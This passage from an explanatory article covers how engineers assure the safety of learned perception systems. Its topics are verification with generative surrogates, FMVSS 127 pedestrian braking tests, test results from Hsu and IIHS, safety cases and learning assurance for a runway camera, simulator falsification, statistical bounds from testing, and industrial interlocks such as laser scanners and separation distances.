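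The problem is also very small, with only two state variables and images of 32 by 32 pixels. If a third variable, such as the obstacle's speed, had to be divided into 100 intervals, the grid would have a million cells, and at the same computing time per cell the greyscale proof would take over 100,000 GPU-hours. If the image covers a 90-degree field of view, a pedestrian half a metre wide is less than half a pixel wide at 20 m.

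### Crashes that no brake could prevent

The procedure falsified more than a third of the greyscale grid, which looks like a poor result for the network. But the grid includes states such as 30 m/s at a distance of 10 m, where a crash is certain whatever the camera shows. The paper's appendix gives the numbers needed to count them. The car slows by 2.53 m/s² without braking, and full braking adds 5.40 m/s², for a total of 7.93 m/s². From speed v, it therefore needs at least

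v²/(2 × 7.93) + 0.025v

metres to stop. The second term arises because the model updates the speed only every 0.05 seconds. The car needs 14.6 m at 15 m/s and 57.5 m at 30 m/s. Averaged over all speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, the distance is 19.3 m, or 32% of the 60 m that the grid covers.

In 3,319 cells, there is at least one state from which even immediate full braking comes too late. No correct method could verify these cells, and the procedure left no cell undecided, so all of them must be among the 3,464 it falsified. Better perception or control could have helped in only the remaining 145 or so falsified cells, about 1.5% of the grid. With generated images, the car therefore brakes almost as well as physics allows, but this does not show whether it would brake as well with images from a real camera.

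### From the surrogate to the camera

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces." They trained and tested their world models on simulated images, as Katz and colleagues did with their generator. A proof for a real car would have to account for the differences between the surrogate and the simulator, and between the simulator and the street.

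One response is to measure how many real images the surrogate can reproduce, which Katz and colleagues call recall. For each training image, a verifier finds the most similar image that the generator can produce for the same state. Recall is the share of training images with a match within a chosen distance, where a distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black. The measure revealed that another generator had learned to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes. But it can't reveal conditions that are missing from the training set, so a generator with perfect recall on 200 metres of dry runway may be unable to draw a wet one.

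Similar images can also produce different outputs, as adversarial perturbations show. Katz and colleagues suggest adding noise to the generated images during verification. The guarantee would extend to real images if the proof held for all changes up to some size and every real image were within that distance of a generated one. For the colour braking model, the typical error of 0.118 is 30 of 255 brightness levels, while the earlier robustness example allowed changes of only two levels. Verifiers are unlikely to handle noise that strong.

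It may be more promising to compare outputs. A real image doesn't have to look like a generated one, as long as the network's estimate falls within the range of estimates that the generated images produce for the same state:

M(x) = all values of N(g(x, z)) for permitted latents z

This is a perception contract. The proof about the surrogate establishes correctness, and engineers can test conformance on real images with the sample sizes discussed earlier. Removing variation from the surrogate makes the contract harder to meet. Without latents, M(x) is a single value that estimates from real images will rarely match exactly, which is why Geng and colleagues needed a margin. Latents limited to ±0.01 make M(x) only slightly wider. Katz and colleagues took a step towards a conformance test when they found that the network's errors scatter similarly on simulator images and generated ones, but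 they didn't count how many estimates fell outside M(x).

Mitra and colleagues describe a method that does use real-world data. It starts with an exact model of what the sensor would measure in ideal conditions and learns only the deviations, such as blur or stray reflections of a laser beam. The proof still depends on the accuracy of the learned noise model, but the method doesn't have to learn the geometry.

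A crash found with a surrogate is easier to confirm than a safety proof that relies on one. An engineer can recreate the distance, speed and sun altitude in the simulator or on a test track and see whether the car fails to stop. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in world models also occur in real systems. To check a verified cell in the same way, the engineer would have to test every state and every kind of light in it.

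### World models on a larger scale

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar structure for AI systems in general. It combines a world model, which predicts how the system's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the physical world, or measure its current condition, precisely enough for such proofs to give strong guarantees about it. The proposal allows for uncertain models and probabilistic guarantees, but the probabilities would still depend on the model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the idea through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. AI systems have since made proofs about software much easier to produce,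 which helps with the verifier. Progress on world models of physical scenes has been slower, and the complete proof for the braking car still relies on a generator that draws practically the same grey image whenever the car is at a given distance.

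## How does testing stand in for the missing specification in cars and aircraft?

The braking car must stay more than Δ away from other objects whenever it moves. This requirement involves only positions and motion, so engineers can check it on a real car without modelling the camera. They put a dummy on a test track, drive towards it and see whether the car stops in time. One run tests the camera, the network, the controller and the brakes together. The people who built the dummy have already decided what counts as a pedestrian. But each run covers only one situation, so the safety argument depends on which situations the engineers choose and how well the results apply to others.

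### A braking rule without a definition of a pedestrian

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) makes such tests a legal requirement. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the car to warn the driver and then brake by itself so that it doesn't touch the dummy. It sets no requirement for images or for a network's output. The table shows the pedestrian tests.

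| Dummy | Speed of the car | Speed of the dummy | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, a quarter of the way across the car's front | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | day |
| Adult crossing from the right, to the middle of the car's front | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | day, low beams, high beams |
| Adult crossing from the left, to the middle | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h | day |
| Child coming out from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | 5 km/h | day |
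| Adult standing in the lane, facing away | 10–55 km/h | 0 | day, low beams, high beams |
| Adult walking along the lane, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h | day, low beams, high beams |

The tester may pick any speed in the range, so a manufacturer can't tune the car to a few known values. The tests are also demanding. An adult dummy crossing from the right starts 4 m from the middle of the car's path and takes about 2.9 seconds to get there. With the brakes from the earlier example, a car travelling at 60 km/h must start braking 26.5 m away, or 1.6 seconds before it would hit the dummy. That leaves the car about 1.3 seconds to detect that the dummy has started to cross.

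Two further tests check for false alarms. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those road crews lay over holes. In the other, it drives between two parked cars at the same speed. In both, the automatic system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of braking. A network that always reports a clear road can satisfy most of the provable properties described earlier, but it would fail every pedestrian test, and one that reports obstacles everywhere would fail the false-alarm tests.

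The rule is final and applies to most cars and light trucks built from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the rule, proposed moving this date to 1 September 2031. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head says the technology has not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

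The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, also challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). Safety campaigners oppose delaying the rule, and *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes one group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. Manufacturers already fit automatic braking to nearly all new US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds under a voluntary commitment, as *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, 2026) reports, so the dispute is about how well the brakes must work.

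### Gaps between the test scenarios

A track test supports a claim about real streets only if the car behaves similarly in similar situations. Tests show that production cars often don't. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, an Enhanced Safety of Vehicles (ESV) conference paper, reports on 11 cars of model year 2020. Each approached an adult dummy at 40 km/h. In some runs the dummy crossed the road, and in others it stood in the lane or walked along it, facing away from the car. The table shows how often five of the cars gave a collision warning.

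| Car | Day, crossing | Day, not crossing | Low beams, crossing | Low beams, not crossing | High beams, crossing | High beams, not crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| 7 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 5 | 11 of 11 | 3 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
| 8 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 7 |
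| 9 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Car 4 never warned of a crossing pedestrian. Car 7 warned of every crossing pedestrian, but in daylight it missed four out of five who were not crossing. A daytime test with only crossing pedestrians would have given car 7 a perfect score, and one with only non-crossing pedestrians would have given car 4 a perfect score. Car 8 warned of every pedestrian in daylight but of none when using low beams.

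Hsu used a statistical test to check whether each car responded consistently to crossing and non-crossing dummies. With low beams, only car 5 failed this check. Car 8 passed because it missed both kinds of dummy every time, so consistency, like local robustness, doesn't imply correctness.

The numbers of runs are small, a warning is not the same as braking, and cars have improved since 2020. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in tests by the motoring organisation AAA, the share of night-time impacts avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. But newer cars still have surprising weaknesses. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tested three 2023 models with an adult dummy in different clothes. The cars approached at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark, with no street lighting or with 10 or 20 lux on the crosswalk. The table shows the average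 reduction in speed for two of the cars with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Car and street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
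| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips, which help human drivers recognise a walking person by their moving limbs. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in all but one run, so the problem is solvable. The IIHS doesn't know why the other two had trouble.

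The Honda slowed less for white clothes at 20 lux than at 10, so more light did not always help. It could therefore be wrong to assume that the car's performance in intermediate light lies between its results in darkness and in bright light. FMVSS 127 relies on something like this assumption. Its daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux and its dark tests allow at most 0.2 lux, so it has no test at the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends for crosswalks. The standard also excludes rain, fog, wet roads and driving towards a low sun.

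The tests are still useful. The IIHS has found that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, although their effect on dark roads is negligible. Regulators can add a dummy with reflective strips and a street lit to 20 lux to the tests, and manufacturers would then fix those cases, but someone has to think of each case first.

### From "detect pedestrians" to one frame in five

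Long before a car reaches the track, its developers need targets for the network itself. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, show how to derive them. The researchers, from Bosch and the University of York, worked on part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their car drives itself in daylight on British roads and uses a stereo camera that takes 30 images a second. They began with a requirement for the whole car, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derived three targets for the object detector:

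- When the car is 50 m from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on it or close to it.
- It must not miss a pedestrian in more than 1 in 5 frames.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position.

The 50 m comes from the braking distance. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by 20 km/h every second, and that a car at 60 km/h then needs around 50 m to stop. At that rate, it would stop in three seconds and 25 m. The 50 m figure may come from the distance a car covers in three seconds at a constant 60 km/h. The longer distance is safer because it gives the car an extra 1.5 seconds to confirm a detection.

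The frame target is based on the design of the next component, which ignores changes that last for only one frame. If engineers apply the target to every group of five successive frames, the detector can never miss the same person twice in a row. If they apply it only to the average, the detector could miss someone in 18 successive frames out of 90, during which the car would travel 10 m. Only the stricter reading deals with misses that share a cause.

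All three targets are measurable, but none defines what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. They would also apply to a detector that didn't use machine learning. Gauerhof and colleagues therefore add requirements for the learned detector's data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For example, the images must show types of crossing found in the UK, from the height and angle of the car's own camera. Boxes drawn around pedestrians must include the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

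An inspector can measure a box to check its size, but the requirements for completeness are vaguer. They call for a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, weather, distances and partly hidden figures, but "sufficient" is itself unspecified, since no formula gives the number of umbrellas or wheelchairs needed.

The case also depends on assumptions about people. To keep the example simple, Gauerhof and colleagues assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing elsewhere either. A safety case at least records such assumptions so that a reviewer can object to them before anyone drives the car.

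Car standards increasingly require developers to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed, such as when a working camera and neural network miss a person. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and provide evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Under ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI in road vehicles, developers must set safety requirements for the learned component, control data sets from collection to maintenance, make a safety argument, and continue monitoring once the car is in use. Both standards leave developers to justify how much data and testing is enough.

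### Learning assurance for a runway camera

Aviation regulators have gone further in formalizing data requirements. In traditional aviation software development, engineers refine requirements step by step into code and then verify them in the opposite order, a process drawn as a V. The Swiss company Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extended the V to a W by adding steps for data and training, and called the result learning assurance. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes how Daedalean applied it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to a camera that guides small aircraft to a runway.

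The main additional steps are these:

1. Engineers define the operating space, the range of conditions from which images will come. They collect images that cover it and measure the labelling errors.
2. They choose error measures and target values before training starts.
3. After training, they run the network on test images that the training team has not used, and look for patterns in its errors.
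4. They repeat the check once the network is on the aircraft's own computer, because the conversion can change its output.
5. An independent review confirms that nobody trained the network on the test images and that the data meet the requirements.

Ideally, a different team builds the test set from the written requirements alone. If the two teams understand the requirements differently, their images will differ, which reveals an ambiguity in the definition of the operating space. This is a practical way to check a specification that exists only in ordinary language.

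Many of the operating limits for the landing camera are exact. The aircraft must be between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles (0.56 and 3.7 km) from the runway, on a path of 2.5 to 8 degrees, with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon and visibility above 4 km. But the runway must also be "fairly maintained" with clearly visible markings, and these conditions are no easier to express in pixels than "no heavy fog".

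During flight, another program should check whether each image belongs to the operating space by looking for images unlike those for which the developers have evidence. The performance guarantees hold only for images that pass this check. The checking program is also learned from examples, so it too can make mistakes.

Daedalean tested a prototype in a Cessna 182 over Florida on 31 March 2021, with FAA staff on board. The report's summary counts 18 approaches in two flights, but its appendix lists 20. On the first approach, the system found the runway from 1.9 nautical miles away, and its guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS path most of the way down. It also worked well on one runway that was not in its training data, even with the sun in the camera's view.

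The failures are more informative:

- On two approaches to another unfamiliar runway, a parallel runway came into view first. The system couldn't settle on the right one, reported high uncertainty and gave no guidance.
- During sharp turns it briefly lost the runway, because the onboard computer could run the detector only every 1.4 seconds.
- On one approach it underestimated the distance, because the runway width in its database was slightly wrong. In the simple camera model, a width that is 5% too small makes every distance 5% too short.
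- Between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway with its two ends.
- In the evening, the FAA pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect. The last landing took place in light well below the system's limits.

The requirements prohibit the system from mistaking a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for a runway, but they don't mention rivers with bridges. The flight test exposed this omission without hurting anyone.

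Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. This seems fair for a prototype, but the team had switched off the program that checks for unfamiliar images because it was unfinished. The flights therefore did not test the part of the design meant to detect when the guarantees no longer apply.

EASA's first guidance on machine learning, published in April 2021, used the landing system as an example and covered systems that assist a human. EASA extended the guidance in 2024 to systems that work in a team with a human, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on a common process standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard is meant to give manufacturers an agreed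 way to develop learned components and regulators an agreed way to assess them.

In the United States, the FAA is also considering a more general approach. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* that existing certification standards may not be adequate for systems with machine learning. Their example is a hypothetical system that uses cameras to steer an aircraft to the runway's centreline after touchdown. They assign it to level A, the strictest level, for systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

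The safety argument rests on three properties, called intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means that the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete. Correctness means that the system does what the description requires in foreseeable conditions, and innocuity means that anything else it contains does no unacceptable harm. For a camera network, intent is the hard part, because engineers must argue that a description they can't write in full is complete.

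### Searching a simulator for a crash

Flight tests and track tests are slow, so developers run many more in simulation. If they choose scenes at random, most runs are wasted on easy ones. Two tools from the University of California, Berkeley, Scenic and VerifAI, help find the hard ones. Scenic is a programming language for describing families of scenes. An engineer might specify a pedestrian 20 to 60 m ahead, within 2 m of the kerb, in clothes of any colour, at any time between noon and dusk. VerifAI picks scenes from this family, runs the complete control loop in a simulator and checks a formula such as the one for the braking car.

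The search works because the formula gives a score as well as a pass or fail. For the braking car's rule, the score of a run is

smallest value of (distance − Δ) while the car is moving

The score is positive if the car met the requirement and negative if it violated it. Suppose Δ, the minimum allowed distance, is 1 m. At noon the car gets no closer than 3.2 m to the pedestrian, so it scores 2.2. At dusk it comes within 1.4 m and scores 0.4. The search program therefore tries more scenes at dusk, puts the pedestrian in darker clothes and finds a run in which the car comes within 0.7 m. That run scores −0.3, which gives the engineer a counterexample. This kind of search is called falsification.

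The formula refers to positions, which are known exactly in simulation, so nobody has to define correct perception. The search also ignores harmless perception errors. Researchers applied both tools to a version of TaxiNet, the taxiing system described earlier, and found conditions that made the simulated aircraft stray far from the centreline or leave the runway. After tracing the causes, they retrained the network and eliminated several of the failures.

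The score is a good guide when performance declines gradually, for example when the network detects people later and later as the light fades, but a poor one when failures are sudden. If the car stops comfortably for every kind of clothing except one with reflective strips, the scores for the other clothes don't indicate that the strips are a problem. The search can also find only failures that the simulator can reproduce, so it would miss the problem with reflective strips in a simulator that renders them badly.

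A search that finds no crash in 10,000 runs doesn't show that crashes are rarer than 1 in 10,000. The search targets failures, so its runs are not a random sample of the situations a car will meet. Estimating how often a machine fails requires a different kind of test.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each independent trial. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after n successes, we set this probability to 5%:

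(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The same formula gave the earlier figure of 30,000 people for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

In Hsu's tests, car 9 gave a warning in all 55 of its runs. The formula puts an upper limit of 5.5% on its miss rate, so the car could still miss one dummy in 18. This limit applies only to a random mixture of those tests, with a dry track and an adult dummy at 40 km/h. It doesn't apply to streets, because the tests weren't a random sample of what happens there.

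Driving on public roads avoids this problem but requires very long distances. In 2024, about 1.2 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its maker would need 3/0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death. Waymo, which operates the largest driverless fleet in the United States, reported 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to September 2025. Even with no deaths, that distance would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 2.4 per 100 million miles, twice the national figure. At that summer's pace of about 30 million miles a quarter, the fleet would have reached 250 million miles in autumn 2026.

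Reaching that distance doesn't settle the question. A car that is safer than a human driver will still be involved in some deaths, since other drivers can run into it, and each death increases the distance needed. If the car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, it takes about 4.5 billion miles to distinguish the difference from chance. The national figure also includes country roads and motorways, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities. The software also changes, and miles driven by last year's network count as evidence for this year's only if the new one is at least as good, which is part of what the test should show.

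Less serious crashes are more common, so evidence about them accumulates faster. Waymo's cars have had considerably fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. This is the best evidence that learned perception can work safely in traffic, and it comes from counting crashes, without specifying what the cameras should see. But it applies to the whole car, including its laser scanners and radar, in the places and conditions where it drove.

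Aviation sets safety targets that testing alone cannot show have been met. In large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which engineers conventionally interpret as fewer than one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 342 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Conventional aircraft software meets such targets through requirements, design reviews and redundancy, with tests as one part of the evidence. A learned component that engineers can only test is therefore a bigger problem in an airliner than in a car.

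### Does the missing specification make builders test?

Some engineers say that builders test perception because nobody can specify it. Astorga and colleagues recommend testing because they see no way to prove conformance, and Salay and colleagues want the car standard to relax its demand for a complete specification.

Others give different reasons, which would still apply even with a perfect definition of a pedestrian. Hsu writes that neural networks are hard to verify by inspection because they are complex and their makers are secretive, whereas anyone can measure how accurately the networks detect things. Paul and colleagues write that learned software is opaque and interacts with the rest of the aircraft in complicated ways.

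Regulators also test things they can specify. US rules check ordinary brakes by measuring how far a car takes to stop, although the physics of braking is well understood. The test is cheap and gives a clear result, and regulators can run it without seeing the manufacturer's designs. NHTSA plans to assess driverless cars the same way. An entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes future tests of driving skills that are to be objective, practicable and repeatable. Regulators would probably have chosen track tests for pedestrian braking even if perception had a formal specification, because such tests fit their usual practice so well.

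Network size is a further obstacle. Even with a generator in place of the missing specification, the complete proof for the greyscale braking car took over 1,000 GPU-hours, and the Bosch camera's images have 1,200 times as many pixels. By comparison, researchers have proved safety-related properties of the networks in ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft how to avoid each other. These networks receive five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. This suggests that proofs are possible when the inputs have a clear meaning, but the networks are also tiny, so we can't tell from this example how much each factor contributed.

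The missing specification has changed development more clearly in aviation than in cars. Aviation standards call for engineers to trace software back to written requirements, and a network trained on images doesn't fit that process. EASA and Daedalean developed learning assurance after examining where the existing guidance fell short, so the gap changed what developers have to do. In cars, the missing specification mainly keeps developers from replacing their tests with a proof, though they would still have good reasons to test even with one.

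## What do physical interlocks guarantee without recognising a person?

Factories have long protected people with interlocks, independent mechanisms that stop a machine or keep it away from people regardless of what its learned software outputs. The simplest is a switch on the gate of a robot's cage. Opening the gate stops the robot, no matter who or what opened it, so nobody has to define what counts as a person.

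Where there is no gate, a sensor can do the same job if engineers replace "person" with a physical criterion, such as any object at least 70 mm wide inside a marked zone. They can then prove that the machine stops in time without assuming anything about a neural network. The proof has other assumptions, but engineers can write them down and check most of them by measuring distances and times.

### A black cylinder in place of a person

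A safety laser scanner sends out pulses of infrared light in a flat fan and times their reflections to measure the distance to whatever the pulses hit. Engineers store the outline of a protective zone in the scanner. If the scanner detects an object inside the zone, it switches off its outputs and the machine stops. A light curtain has a row of infrared beams between two posts and stops the machine when something interrupts a beam.

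The current standard for these scanners is IEC 61496-3. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025) defines the detection zone as the region where the scanner detects a specified test piece with at least a required probability. For a scanner with a flat zone, the test piece is a cylinder. The manufacturer states the smallest diameter the scanner can detect, which must be between 30 and 200 mm. Acktar's *Safety Scanner calibration*, a product page for test targets, gives the required reflectivity of the black cylinder as only 1.6% to 2.0% of the scanner's light. The minimum reflectivity is based on people's clothing, so a scanner that detects this cylinder should also detect a leg in dark trousers.

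An engineer can check much of this by geometry. In one design in the standard, neighbouring beams are at most half a cylinder's diameter apart, so at least one complete beam always hits the cylinder. For a cylinder 70 mm in diameter and 5 m away, the beams can be up to 35 mm apart, or 0.4 degrees.

This specification defines which objects must make the machine stop, and pedestrian detection has no equivalent. Such a definition is possible because the scanner has the easier task of detecting an object without distinguishing a person from a cardboard box. The standard doesn't cover complex object classification.

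IEC also notes that a scanner may miss a mirror-like surface, which can reflect the pulse in another direction, or an object darker than the test piece, which may reflect too little light. The standard contains no requirements or tests for outdoor use.

The scanner must also detect any fault that reduces its ability to detect the test piece, and lock the machine out when it finds one. A scanner with a rotating mirror can check itself by measuring a reference object at a known position outside the zone. A camera network has no equivalent check, because detecting one known dummy wouldn't show that it can detect people.

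Hokuyo, a scanner manufacturer, lists the certificates a safety laser scanner needs in *The standards for safety LiDAR*. They include SIL 2, a reliability level that requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. This figure covers faults in the device but not the case where a person steps over the zone the scanner monitors.

Cameras can be protective devices too. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning such devices, includes ones with stereo vision. These measure distance by comparing two views, so they can detect that something occupies a space without classifying it.

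### How far away must the zone begin?

A machine takes time to stop, so the sensor has to react while the person is still some distance away. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, calls the minimum distance between the sensor's zone and the danger the separation distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

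S = K·T + D + Z

- K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a moving hand or arm.
- T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped.
- D is how far a part of the body can reach past the sensor before the sensor reacts.
- Z covers other effects, such as measurement error or weakening brakes.

Suppose a scanner monitors the floor around a robot arm that stops within 0.5 seconds of a detection. The scanner detects only legs, so a person can lean over the edge of its zone. Leuze's *Parallel approach*, a calculation guide from another manufacturer, gives a fixed D of 1.2 m for this. With 0.1 m for measurement error,

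S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 2.1 m

The edge of the zone must therefore be at least 2.1 m from anywhere the arm can reach. In the worst case, a person gets 0.1 m into the zone before the scanner detects her, then walks another 0.8 m while the robot stops. By the time it has stopped, her feet are 1.2 m from the area the arm can reach and her outstretched fingers are just at its edge.

This is a closed-loop safety proof like the one for the braking car. The invariant is that either the robot has stopped or everyone is far enough away for it to stop in time. K·T corresponds to the distance the car covers before it stops, and Z includes the error bound. The proof doesn't depend on what the robot's learned software does before the stop.

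For hands reaching through a vertical light curtain, the engineer first calculates the minimum distance from the curtain to the hazard using a hand speed of 2 m/s. If the machine stops in 0.3 seconds and no further allowance is needed, the distance is 600 mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, the engineer may recalculate at 1.6 m/s. That gives 480 mm, but the distance must be at least 500 mm, so the curtain can be placed 500 mm from the hazard.

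### What the distance takes for granted

The most obvious assumption is the limit on how fast people move. ISO 13855 doesn't consider people who run, jump or fall, and it applies only to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 5 m/s would cover 2.5 m in the half second the robot takes to stop, so she could reach it while it was still moving. Employers can ban running and keep children out of a factory, but a city can't do this on its streets.

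The stopping time is another assumption, which engineers establish partly by testing. According to Pilz, they use the longest of 10 measurements. Ten independent measurements show with 95% confidence only that at most 26% of stops take longer than the longest one measured, so the tolerances added for wear and friction matter. Unlike with a neural network that processes camera images, engineers know what makes brakes slower and can inspect them for it.

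The guarantee also requires that nobody can reach the danger without passing through the detection zone. In *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025), Markus Erdorf, a safety consultant at Leuze, explains how the 2024 edition of the positioning standard closed some gaps in coverage. The previous edition allowed two-beam barriers in justified cases, and the lowest beam could be 300 mm above the floor. The new edition limits the height of the lowest beam to 200 mm and the space between beams to 400 mm. The highest beam must still be at 900 mm, so a barrier now needs at least three beams. The people revising the standard also looked at workplace accidents, but anyone could have found these gaps beforehand by measuring whether a person fits through them, a check that is impossible for gaps in a training set.

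The machine also mustn't restart while someone is inside the protected space. If a person can stand completely inside it, the standard requires extra measures, such as putting the restart button where nobody inside can reach it.

### Robot cells, warehouse trucks and train platforms

In a fenced robot cell, the interlock can lock the gate until the robot has stopped, so nobody can enter too early, regardless of how fast they approach. A monitored zone can also be three-dimensional. DGUV, the German association of accident insurers, describes a sensor mounted above an industrial robot that monitors a cylindrical space around the robot.

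ISO 13855 also defines speed and separation control, in which the machine changes its speed or path to keep the required distance from a person. The machine does not have to stop completely whenever someone passes by, but this method requires a reliable measurement of the person's position.

Driverless warehouse trucks carry their protective zone with them. Acktar notes that they need bumpers or "virtual bumpers", meaning sensors that detect people before contact. For a moving machine, the separation distance has an additional term for the machine's own movement. If the truck doesn't accelerate before it brakes, this term is

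v·T − (b/2)·t²

where v is its speed, b its braking strength and t the braking time. Suppose a truck travels at 2 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s² for one second. T is 1.2 seconds, and the truck moves 1.4 m before it stops. The term equals 0.2v + v²/(2b), which is exactly the braking car's threshold. If a person walks towards the truck, she covers another 1.92 m in the same time. The two distances add up to about 3.3 m, before any allowance for reach or measurement error.

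Many of Amazon's warehouse robots work in fenced areas, and employees who have to enter wear a vest with a radio transmitter that makes nearby robots slow down or stop. This replaces recognising a person with detecting a radio signal. The signal is much easier to specify than a human figure, but the vest protects only people who wear it.

On many driverless metro lines, a wall with doors separates the platform from the track, and a train can leave only when the doors are shut and locked. The builders of Lyon's driverless line D instead used infrared beams in the stations, which stop the trains if something falls onto the track. Neither system has to recognise a passenger. With platform doors, someone could get trapped between the doors and the train, so operators have to make that gap too narrow for a person or monitor it separately.

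In 2025, Agility Robotics' two-legged humanoid robot Digit moved containers in a warehouse, inside a work cell that people stayed out of while it ran. Simply cutting the power is a poor way to stop such a robot safely, because it has to balance actively and would fall over. Digit is about 1.75 m tall, so a fall towards the fence could add roughly that much to the distance needed between them. Also in 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. Until a robot can stop safely next to a person, the safety argument is much simpler with a fence than with a network that recognises people.

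### A laser detector with a theorem

Cars can't drive inside a fence, but they can also detect objects without classifying them. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues analysed Depth Clustering, a conventional program that finds obstacles in a car's lidar measurements. They also showed why collision avoidance doesn't require labels: the controller needs only the combined area that obstacles occupy, because a route that avoids this area avoids every obstacle. Labels still help to predict where objects will move.

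The program first separates the ground from everything above it. In each direction, it starts with the lowest laser beam and calculates the slope between each measured point and the next. On flat ground the slope is zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the program counts the new point, and all points above it, as part of an obstacle.

For an upright obstacle on flat ground, Bansal and colleagues proved that the program detects it exactly when one of two conditions holds:

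1. At least two beams hit the obstacle.
2. One beam hits it, and the slope from the last ground point to that beam's point is more than 10 degrees.

The first condition is sufficient because one of two points on an upright surface lies directly above the other, so the slope between them is 90 degrees. The slope must therefore jump by at least 45 degrees somewhere between the ground and the second point.

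The height of a beam at distance D is

H = h − D·tan ξ

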